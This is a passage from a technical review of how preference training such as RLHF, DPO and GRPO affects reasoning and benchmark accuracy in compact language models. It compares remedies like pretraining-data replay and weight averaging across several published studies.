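The recovery depended heavily on whether the prompt included worked examples. Without them, the pretraining text barely changed the PPO model's scores on SQuAD (45.37 to 45.46) and DROP (14.70 to 14.71), which stayed below the base model's 51.97 and 17.68. Adding worked examples raised the SQuAD score by 2.7 points for the PPO model, 6.9 for the base model, and 12.9 for the model with pretraining text. The pretraining text may therefore have mainly restored the ability to pick up the expected form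 of an answer from examples. These two tests suggest little benefit for users who ask questions without giving examples, although the translation score without examples rose from 19.85 to 25.77.

### Putting pretraining text back into the training

The remedy adds one term to the RLHF objective:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

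J_RLHF is the earlier objective, reward minus the KL penalty. D_pre is the pretraining collection, so the added term is γ times the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. For each small batch, the training program computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient on some pretraining text, multiplies the second by γ, and adds the two before updating the weights. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode, which doubled the training time.

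The approximation used earlier for forgetting helps explain why this works. Let L_pref now be the loss that PPO pushes down and L_old the loss on pretraining text. A step with both gradients changes the old loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{pref}}+\gamma\,\|\nabla L_{\text{old}}\|^2\big)$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it always pushes the old loss down. Even when the two gradients oppose each other, the old loss does not rise as long as

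$$\gamma\;\geq\;-\frac{\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{pref}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{old}}\|^2}$$

The added text stops the forgetting above this threshold and only slows it below. However, the threshold applies to the loss on pretraining text, and benchmark scores may not track that loss exactly.

Ouyang and colleagues found a rough threshold when they tried a range of coefficients on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP recovered when γ was 20 or more, though sensitivity varied by task. Reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but labellers' ratings of the answers hardly changed. A value of 27.8 worked for this model and for their 6- and 175-billion-parameter models. Because they used SQuAD and DROP to look for a suitable coefficient, the recovery on those two tests partly reflects tuning. Translation and HellaSwag, which also improved, are a fairer check. However,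 with the added text, the small model lost the gain in truthfulness that PPO had brought on TruthfulQA.

A stronger KL penalty, which needs no extra data, didn't fully restore SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by setting γ to zero and raising the penalty coefficient β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times their default of 0.02. They also used the base GPT-3 model as the reference, so the penalty pulled the model towards the checkpoint whose scores they wanted to recover.

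The penalty probably failed because it acts only on the training prompts, few of which resembled SQuAD or DROP. The training prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In a sample of such prompts that labellers sorted by type, 46% asked for open-ended writing and under 3% asked a question about a supplied text. The penalty's failure therefore suggests that, of the two parts of the recipe explanation, what the model trained on mattered more at this size than how far its outputs had moved on the training prompts.

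### Averaging the weights from before and after

Mixing in pretraining text requires access to it, and most developers who release a model don't release the text. Model averaging needs only two checkpoints. Lin and colleagues applied it to the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA as follows:

1. Save the SFT model, whose weights are θ₀.
2. Run preference training from that checkpoint in the usual way, which gives new weights θ.
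3. Choose a ratio α between 0 and 1 and mix each weight with its counterpart:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

4. Measure the reward and the benchmark scores of the mixed model for several values of α, and keep the one with the best balance.

If a weight was 0.50 before preference training and 0.60 after it, a mixing ratio of 0.2 gives 0.52. Lin and colleagues mixed only the weights of the linear layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Mixing involves no training, so trying another ratio requires little more than rerunning the tests. A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so mixing them does not simply blend the two models' answers, and the mixed model can score better or worse than both.

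They compared averaging with other ways to limit forgetting, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, LoRA, penalising changes to the output probabilities (a form of distillation), and keeping a running average of the weights during training. All of these reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, averaging preserved benchmark scores better than nearly every alternative. In separate runs with PPO, KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a better balance. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found when they increased the KL penalty.

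For most of these comparisons, Lin and colleagues collected the best answers from one ordinary rejection-sampling run, then fine-tuned the SFT model on them, adding one method at a time. The ranking therefore applies to learning from a fixed set of good answers, and might change if each method also influenced which answers the model generated.

A penalty on weight changes and an average with the old weights both keep the final model near its starting point, yet averaging did better, so the direction of the remaining change must matter as well as its size. Moving too far is still harmful. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, took the weight change that separates a base model from its published assistant version and extended it past the assistant. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, going twice the original distance cut accuracy on the hardest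 MATH problems from 55.8% to 0.6%.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a general setting and report that it reduces the tax without lowering alignment performance. Under both their formula and their implementation notes, this setting combines 80% of the SFT checkpoint's weights with 20% of the preference-trained model's. It would be remarkable if a model with such a small preference-trained share kept the full benefit of preference training, but much less so if α stood for the SFT share instead. It is therefore safer to test both 0.2 and 0.8 on one's own checkpoints before adopting the recommendation. The test takes two rounds of evaluation and no training.

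### Replay against averaging

Lin and colleagues also tested experience replay, which mixes old data into new training. They chose OpenLLaMA partly because its pretraining data is public. The preference-training data came to about 400 million tokens, and they added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation.

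They attribute this to coverage. The sample is four times 400 million tokens, or 1.6 billion, which is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining collection. (They give the share as 0.03%, which corresponds to 400 million.) A sample this small may contain hardly any of the text that supports a particular ability. Averaging doesn't depend on a sample, because the old weights already reflect the whole collection.

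This conflicts less than it seems to with the success of Ouyang and colleagues. In the InstructGPT experiment, the pretraining text recovered the most points on SQuAD, a reading test, and replay also beat averaging on reading in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In translation, where Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat replay, Ouyang and colleagues recovered only about 60% of the loss. They also did not test averaging the SFT and PPO checkpoints, the stronger alternative that Lin and colleagues used, so their results show only that replay beats no remedy or a stronger KL penalty.

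The two studies also differed in the amount and weight of the old data. Lin and colleagues strengthened replay only by adding more text, up to a ratio of four. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and used a ratio of eight, after finding that the loss on pretraining text often rose during training at a ratio of four. The ratios aren't strictly comparable because one team counted tokens and the other counted examples, but Lin and colleagues may have applied replay too weakly to stop the forgetting. A fair comparison would give replay a separate coefficient and tune it as carefully as α.

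### A different ratio for each group of layers

Plain averaging applies the same α throughout the network. To see whether some layers benefit more than others, Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input group (1 to 8), a middle group (9 to 17) and an output group (18 to 26). They averaged one group at a time and left the other two as they were after preference training. Averaging the input group raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, whether the model was trained with rejection sampling, DPO or PPO.

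They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose that two classifiers each rely on n weak features of their input, that n_o of these features are common to both, and that each feature fails with probability p. A single classifier then has accuracy F((1−p)√n), where F is an increasing function. If the two tasks use the same set of labels, the averaged classifier has accuracy

$$F\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

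Averaging multiplies the quantity inside F by √(2n/(n+n_o)). This factor is 1.41 when the two sets share no features, 1.15 when they share half, and 1 when they share all, in which case averaging gains nothing. Averaging helps because two different sets of features seldom fail at the same time. But if the tasks have nothing in common, each set is useless for the other task, and averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged.

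Lin and colleagues argue that the layers nearest the input do work every task needs, such as representing words. Answering politely and translating French use those layers in similar ways, so averaging them should help both.

The experiment with layer groups agrees with this prediction, but the improvement from averaging the input layers is better established than the explanation for it. Preference training starts from the SFT checkpoint, so the two models presumably share most of their low-level features, and the formula predicts almost no gain when the overlap is nearly complete. The simplified model also implies that averaging never harms an unrelated task, but in practice averaging the whole network loses some reward.

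Their refined method, heterogeneous model averaging, gives each group its own ratio, α₁, α₂ and α₃, and searches for the combination with the highest reward while holding the mean of the three at a chosen α. Running reinforcement learning to find three numbers would be wasteful, so they instead have the preference-trained model answer the training prompts and keep about 2,000 of its high-reward answers. They then adjust only the three ratios to make those answers as probable as possible under the mixed model. The search needs no data from the tasks they want to protect. Three groups worked better than six or nine, probably because more ratios let the search overfit the reward, which lowered reading scores.

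They also applied the method, with α at 0.2, to two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO: Zephyr-7B-β (built on Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate is how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt set.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β after DPO | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
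| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma after DPO | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose. The common-sense gains, at 0.1 and 0.2 points, are too small to mean much, while the reading gains are between 1 and 1.5 points. The table compares the averaged models with the DPO models and omits the SFT checkpoints. It therefore shows that averaging helped, but not how much DPO had lowered the scores or what share of that loss averaging recovered.

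### Recovering calibration as well as accuracy

More recent work has widened the aim of averaging to include calibration. Hu and colleagues averaged the base and assistant ("instruct") versions of published models, and measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

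$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\,\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, n is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the group's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.45 means confidence and accuracy differ by 45 percentage points on average.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, post-training hardly changed the accuracy of most compact models but badly damaged their calibration by making them overconfident. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 43.1%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.45. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

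The next table shows results for an equal mix of base and instruct weights (α = 0.5 in the notation above). The last three columns show accuracy on the hardest level of MATH.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, instruct (%) | MMLU-Pro, mixed (%) | ECE, instruct | ECE, mixed | MATH, base (%) | MATH, instruct (%) | MATH, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1 | 29.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 10.7 |
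| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 36.4 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8 | 30.4 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 7.3 | 38.1 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 45.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 22.6 | 49.0 | 29.0 |

On the multiple-choice test, the mixed models scored higher than both parent models, and mixing removed more than half of the calibration error. Hu and colleagues describe the accuracy gain as marginal for the smaller Gemma models, though Qwen2.5-3B gained 3.6 points. They have no formal theory of why a mixture can be more accurate than either parent, but they tentatively suggest that post-training drives a model into a narrow region of weights where it becomes overconfident, and that averaging moves it back towards a broader region.

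On hard mathematics, however, the equal mix scored 11 to 20 points lower than the instruct versions of these models. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost all of its gain in maths even when the mix was 90% instruct model, scoring 10.5% compared with the instruct model's 21.8%. Post-training had made all four models much better at these problems. Averaging with the base model therefore loses some of the improvement from post-training, even as it recovers what the base model did better.

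The effect of averaging therefore depends heavily on which two checkpoints are mixed. Hu and colleagues mixed the finished assistant with the pretrained model, which partly undoes every stage in between, including whatever training had taught the model to set out a solution. Lin and colleagues mixed the checkpoints from before and after the preference stage, so both would contain any maths learned in SFT. That is the safer choice for a developer worried about preference training alone. But they did not test multi-step mathematics, so their results do not show whether this narrower kind of averaging protects a compact model's maths.

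Averaging can also weaken safety training. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.8 and the base model 60.3. A mix with only 10% base weights lost the whole gain, scoring 58.1. Most of the Qwen mixtures scored about 2 points below the base model on this test, although Hu and colleagues argue that no mixed model is less safe than its publicly available base. Averaging weights to recover accuracy therefore requires repeating the safety tests on the mixed model.

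Another option is to train for calibration directly instead of repairing it afterwards. *EpiCaR* (2026) takes this approach and uses averaged base and instruct weights as a baseline.

### The loss that remains

Those who think some loss is unavoidable can cite the losses that remain after these remedies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-wise method reduces the alignment tax without eliminating it, and they call for work on a theoretical lower limit. Even with pretraining text mixed into its fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 1.5 points below its base model on DROP and 3.7 points below it in translation. Ouyang and colleagues say removing such losses will take further work.

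A better mix of data or a better ratio might reduce the remaining loss further, so that loss does not prove that a limit exists. Young's proof sets a limit under certain assumptions, but it depends on the angles between safety and other skills inside a particular model, which neither team measured. Each team ran its most detailed search for a remedy on a single small model, one with 1.3 billion parameters and the other with 3 billion. Changing the recipe recovered much of the lost performance in these models, which is hard to explain if size alone determines the loss. Experiments at a single size can't show whether the same effort would have removed the rest of the loss in a larger model.

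## The case that preference training can keep or improve reasoning

A third view is that preference training has no fixed effect on reasoning and instead strengthens whatever separates the better answers in the data from the worse ones. If the preferred answers are mostly the more polite ones, the model becomes more polite and may lose some accuracy, but if they are mostly the correct ones, accuracy should rise. Model size and the rest of the training recipe would still matter, but whether accuracy rises or falls would depend mainly on the answer pairs.

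The gradient of the DPO loss gives this view some support. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,u\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where u is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if both answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. Take two solutions to the cookie problem from GSM8K. Both begin by working out that Beth has eight dozen cookies, but one then gives 96 cookies and the other 86. The shared opening drops out, and the update favours the right number over the wrong one. If both solutions had been correct and only one had ended with a friendly remark, the update would have concerned only the remark.

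Real preference pairs usually differ in more than one way. A correct solution may also be longer or better laid out than the wrong one, and the loss rewards all of these differences together.

### DPO and its variants on Mistral-7B

Maths improved and other kinds of reasoning changed little in an early test with general chat data. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 answer pairs, using DPO and three variants. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one to limit overfitting, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT term.

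They tried each method from three starting points: the pretrained Mistral model, Mistral after SFT on example conversations, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. The table gives the results for DPO and KTO, and for SFT from two of the starting points. The reasoning column averages seven tests, mostly of common sense.

| Starting model | Training | Reasoning (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
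| Pretrained | SFT | 66.1 | 26.8 | 60.9 |
| After SFT | DPO | 68.3 | 30.6 | 59.9 |
| After SFT | KTO | 68.8 | 34.7 | 59.5 |
| Pretrained | DPO | 70.6 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Pretrained | KTO | 71.1 | 42.2 | 62.3 |
| Instruction-tuned | SFT | 69.3 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | DPO | 70.3 | 33.6 | 61.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | KTO | 70.6 | 38.3 | 61.7 |

Compared with the SFT checkpoint, the DPO model scored 3.9 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than sampling error would explain, and 1 point lower on MMLU. All four methods raised GSM8K scores and lowered MMLU scores, so the same training could count as a gain or a loss depending on the benchmark.

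Saeidi and colleagues conclude that these methods leave reasoning accuracy about the same as SFT does. They report a reasoning average of 65.6% for DPO after SFT, but the seven scores behind it average 68.3%, as the table shows. About two thirds of the rise over SFT comes from one test, which involves judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Without that test the gain is 0.8 points, so their conclusion roughly holds despite the error.

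Models trained from the pretrained model scored higher than those trained from the SFT checkpoint. The comparison doesn't include the pretrained model's score before this further training, so these models may have gained ability or may only have avoided a loss that SFT caused. On the instruction-tuned release, DPO scored 4.1 points lower on GSM8K than SFT, but that comparison, like Li's experiments, used the two methods as alternatives.

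These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model in the comparison solved 42% of GSM8K, less than half the share that the strongest compact models now solve. The preference data also was not specific to maths, so it gave only an indirect test of whether training on correct answers makes a model more accurate.

### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

Maths offers a cheap way to build pairs that differ in correctness, because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had a model write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They sorted the solutions by whether the final number was right and matched right ones with wrong ones, aiming for ten pairs per problem. After training on the pairs, they had the new model write fresh solutions and repeated the process, for four rounds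 in all. Their loss adds an SFT term on the right solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |y_w| is the length of the correct solution in tokens, and α, the weight of the added term, is set to 1. The reference model in the DPO term is the model from the previous round.

The accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is far too large to count as compact, rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round of DPO with an added SFT term, and to 81.6% after four. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%, below the 65.2% from SFT on only the correct solutions. Pairs that differ in correctness were therefore not enough to make DPO better than imitation. Plain DPO made the correct solutions less likely, which the SFT term prevented. SFT alone raised the probability of the wrong solutions as well as the correct ones.

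This method may suit a weak model less well, because a problem yields a preference pair only if the model's attempts include both a right and a wrong solution. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem has about a 45% chance of producing at least one right solution in 30 attempts. Pang and colleagues addressed this by adding the human-written solution to the preferred solutions where needed. They checked only the final number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as right.

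Comparing single steps can avoid rewarding such solutions. One treats the correct beginning of a solution, s_{<k}, as part of the prompt and pairs a correct next step s_w with a wrong one s_l:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})-h_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})]\big)$$

When preference training compares whole solutions, it penalizes everything after the first mistake in the losing answer, including later steps that follow correctly from the wrong number. Comparing single steps penalizes only the mistake, but a person or another model has to find the first wrong step, whereas checking a final answer requires only an answer key.

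In a more recent comparison, Li trained compact models on maths preference pairs built from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. DPO raised accuracy most at 1.5 billion parameters, by 18 points, but accuracy also rose at the other sizes: from 19.6% to 34.0% at 0.5 billion, from 10.7% to 14.4% at 3 billion, and from 75.8% to 83.9% at 7 billion. At 3 billion, where trouble with the answer format kept scores low, the gain was no larger than the difference between two runs.

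Answer format also affects the comparison with SFT. At 7 billion parameters, SFT reached 76.4%, 7.4 points below DPO, but a more lenient scoring program raised the SFT score by 3.9 points. Up to about half of DPO's lead could therefore be due to tidier formatting.

Training on GSM8K pairs barely changed the models' other abilities. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average score over ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of what a pronoun refers to) was 59.3% before DPO and 59.2% after. On MATH, models trained by five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, although their GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points. The training thus did little harm elsewhere, but much of what the models learned seems to have been specific to GSM8K.

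Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better than the original DPO. KTO, which led in Saeidi and colleagues' experiment, finished within a point of DPO. The best version, ORPO, builds SFT into its loss and scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which fits what Pang and colleagues found but could be chance. The standard error of a difference was about 1.4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains of 2 or 3 points and doesn't show that the choice of loss is irrelevant.

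### Scores before and after DPO in released models

Developers rarely publish scores for each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI releases the intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) started from the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and ran DPO on five existing preference datasets. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short stories.

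| Test (% correct) | After SFT | Tülu | ORPO mix | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.8 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| MATH | 7.6 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| MuSR | 37.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 37.4 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| MMLU | 60.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 60.9 |

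UltraFeedback, the general chat data that Saeidi and colleagues used, raised GSM8K by more than 10 points here. This gain is far beyond sampling error and shows that preference data doesn't have to consist of maths pairs to raise a compact model's maths score. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain comes from better calculation and how much from a clearer layout or more regular answers. A mixture selected from these datasets scored even higher on GSM8K, at 78.1%.

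The code pairs raised both maths scores but lowered ARC-Challenge by 2.8 points, MuSR by 1.2 and BBH by 0.7. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the 95% interval for a difference between two scores is about 4 points either way, assuming the scores are independent. The ARC-Challenge drop may be chance, although the other four datasets all raised that score. The results suggest that a dataset can help one kind of reasoning and harm another.

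The most complete stage-by-stage scores come from the next generation of these models, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The paper's 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out long working before it answers, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Each score is the mean of three evaluation runs.

| Test | What it asks for | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
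|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition maths | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition maths | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Harder competition maths | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
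| MMLU | Exam questions | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | Obeying exact instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

Ettinger and colleagues report 17 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model, of which DPO raised 11 and lowered six. On MATH, the model gave about a third more wrong answers after DPO. Its 5-point gains on AIME are about one and a half questions each, since each year's test has only 30. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than its SFT checkpoint on all 17.

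The DPO pairs that Ettinger and colleagues built support the idea that the contrast between answers matters most. For each prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the winning answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the losing one, with no check on which was correct. The larger model is right more often, so the pairs differ in correctness on average. Further SFT on the larger model's answers lowered Olmo's performance, but the same answers worked as winning answers in DPO when paired with worse ones.

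For the "Instruct" version, which answers without reasoning at length first, they initially tried pairs in which strong models had written nearly all the answers. These pairs did worse than an older dataset, probably because the winning and losing answers were too alike. Performance improved once they made sure each pair had a poor losing answer. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores, so the topic of a prompt evidently does not determine what the model learns from the pair.

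Larger models also write longer answers, so the pairs favour length as well as correctness. Ettinger and colleagues note that extra length helps on reasoning tests, and for the Instruct version they limited the length difference within each conversational pair to 100 tokens. Some of the Think model's gain may therefore come from writing more before answering. That benefit is real, but it makes each answer slower and more expensive.

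They also chose the learning rate and the amount of preference data by comparing several values on their own test suite. Too much data lowered performance, and the best amount varied by task. A developer who runs DPO once with default settings should expect weaker results.

### Rewards that a program can check

In the last stage of Olmo 3's training, many of the rewards were verifiable, which means that a program computes them by checking an answer. The training objective can stay the same as in RLHF, but the check takes the place of the reward model and returns, say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, has the model write several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

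$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where R_i is its reward. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. As with correctness-based pairs, the model learns from the contrast between its own right and wrong answers, but it writes new ones throughout training.

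A program that checks answers gives no credit for fluency when the final number is wrong, unlike a reward model fitted to people's choices. But a program can check a sum or a piece of code, not whether an explanation is helpful, so Olmo 3's training also used a language model as a judge for general chat.

In Li's experiments, a form of GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 58.0% on GSM8K, about 4 points above SFT and 9 above DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, it scored 1.5 points below DPO and used 46 times as much compute. Li suggests that the smaller model didn't produce enough correct solutions to learn from. On MATH, GRPO and DPO scored within 0.1 points of each other even at 1.5 billion parameters.

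Student work offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. A Stanford project with a 0.5-billion-parameter model found that reinforcement learning raised maths accuracy, while DPO did not consistently beat SFT at following instructions. These findings come from different tasks, so they don't show which method is better for reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Instruction Following and Math Reasoning* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same two kinds of task with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its maths task is Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and a few lines of code can check the answers.

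Verifiable rewards also have side effects, including a narrower range of solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same maths problems with either SFT or DAPO, a relative of GRPO. On the Minerva maths test, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems at the first attempt and the SFT model 36.0%, so DAPO is the better choice for a user who asks once. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the SFT model solved 66.9% and the DAPO model only 55.2%. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model solved fewer of the hard ones.

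The SFT checkpoint with the best score may also be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that every version of SFT tested improved Qwen3-4B, but that several left the model significantly worse off after reinforcement learning.

Training on verifiable rewards can also cause forgetting. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, only on reasoning problems and without a KL penalty. Its accuracy on the visual maths test MathVerse rose from 26.3% to 40.7%, but its score on LISA, a test of marking out the part of an image that a question describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Phan and colleagues describe a general loss of non-reasoning skills, but seven of their nine benchmarks improved, including several tests of reading and understanding images. The clear loss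 was on LISA, a task far removed from the training data.

Four simple ways of mixing in general data prevented it, giving LISA scores between 64.8 and 66.8, although the maths gains were smaller. One of the four also used a KL penalty, which did not improve the LISA score and was associated with lower reasoning scores.

Phan and colleagues' own method, RECAP, also changes the weight of each training objective k as training proceeds:

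$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)}$$

K is the number of objectives and T is a constant, normally 5. The score s_k is higher when the loss on that objective is still falling or fluctuates a lot, so weight moves away from rewards the model has already learned, such as using the right format. RECAP reached 67.2 on LISA and 40.8% on MathVerse, which suggests that a better recipe can avoid trading one for the other. It is less clear how much the reweighting contributed. Late in training, the scores of a stable reward and an unstable one differ by about 0.3, so with T at 5 their weights differ by only about 6%. That seems too small to explain RECAP's 4.8-point lead over equal weighting on MathVerse, unless larger differences early in training had a lasting effect.

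### Whether the alignment tax can be negative

Some researchers argue that alignment training can improve capability in general. The online essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as its main example. RLHF makes a model's output less toxic, but the leading AI companies adopted it largely because it also made their models more useful and so more competitive. Its authors hope for other techniques like it, because companies would have a commercial reason to use them even if they cared little about safety.

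This evidence has little bearing on reasoning in compact models. A more useful model is not necessarily more accurate, and the essay's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model doesn't isolate preference training from the other training in between. The essay also quotes Bai and colleagues' finding that models below about 10 billion parameters do perform worse after preference training.

Several readers objected to the argument itself. One pointed out that people who rate answers for RLHF usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. Rewarding helpfulness alone would probably produce an even more capable model, so training for harmlessness may still reduce capability even when RLHF raises it overall. The authors replied that the gain in capability is integral to how RLHF works. Another reader argued that the comparison should include other uses of the same money. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter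 model illustrates this, since SFT raised its GSM8K score more than DPO did and is cheaper.

Gains from training on pairs of right and wrong maths solutions are weak evidence for a negative alignment tax. The winner in such a pair is by definition the correct answer, so the training is closer to maths practice than to alignment, and it doesn't show what happens when people choose winners for their tone or tact. General preference data is the better test, and the results are mixed. It raised GSM8K scores for Mistral and OLMo 2, but InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA scored lower on reading and translation. These findings are compatible, because a model could become better at setting out a long solution and worse at giving a short answer from a passage.

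Olmo 3 comes closest to a negative tax in a compact model. Its average score on safety tests rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning, and every other reported score was also higher after reinforcement learning than after SFT. But only about 6% of the prompts in the DPO data concerned safety, and many of the others came from maths, programming and science. The result shows that a developer can improve safety and reasoning in the same course of training, but not that the safety examples helped the model reason. They may have harmed its reasoning by less than the rest of the data improved it.

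## Whether the loss shrinks as models grow

Running the same preference training on several sizes of one model family can help separate the three explanations. If small models lose accuracy because they lack spare capacity, the loss should shrink steadily with size. If the training recipe causes the loss, it should be similar at every size, or vary only because a setting such as the learning rate suits some sizes better than others. If the effect depends on the answer pairs, accuracy should rise or fall according to which pairs are used. Size would then matter mainly when each model generates the answers for its own pairs, because larger models get more of them right.

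### Opposite trends in the two founding studies

Bai and colleagues found losses in small models and gains at 13 and 52 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 6 and 175 billion parameters, in addition to the 1.3-billion-parameter model whose results appear above. The table shows the PPO score minus the SFT score at each size, using prompts with worked examples, so a negative number is a loss.

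| Test | Form of the answer | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Written | +1.5 | −1.6 | −14.0 |
| DROP | Written | −2.2 | −3.9 | −8.1 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on one passage) | Written | −4.1 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| French to English | Written | −3.1 | −1.8 | −8.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choice | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| SST (is a film review positive or negative?) | Choice | −11.5 | −5.3 | +0.8 |

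The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost the most on all four tests with written answers. This counts against the capacity argument, since the largest model should have the most spare capacity.

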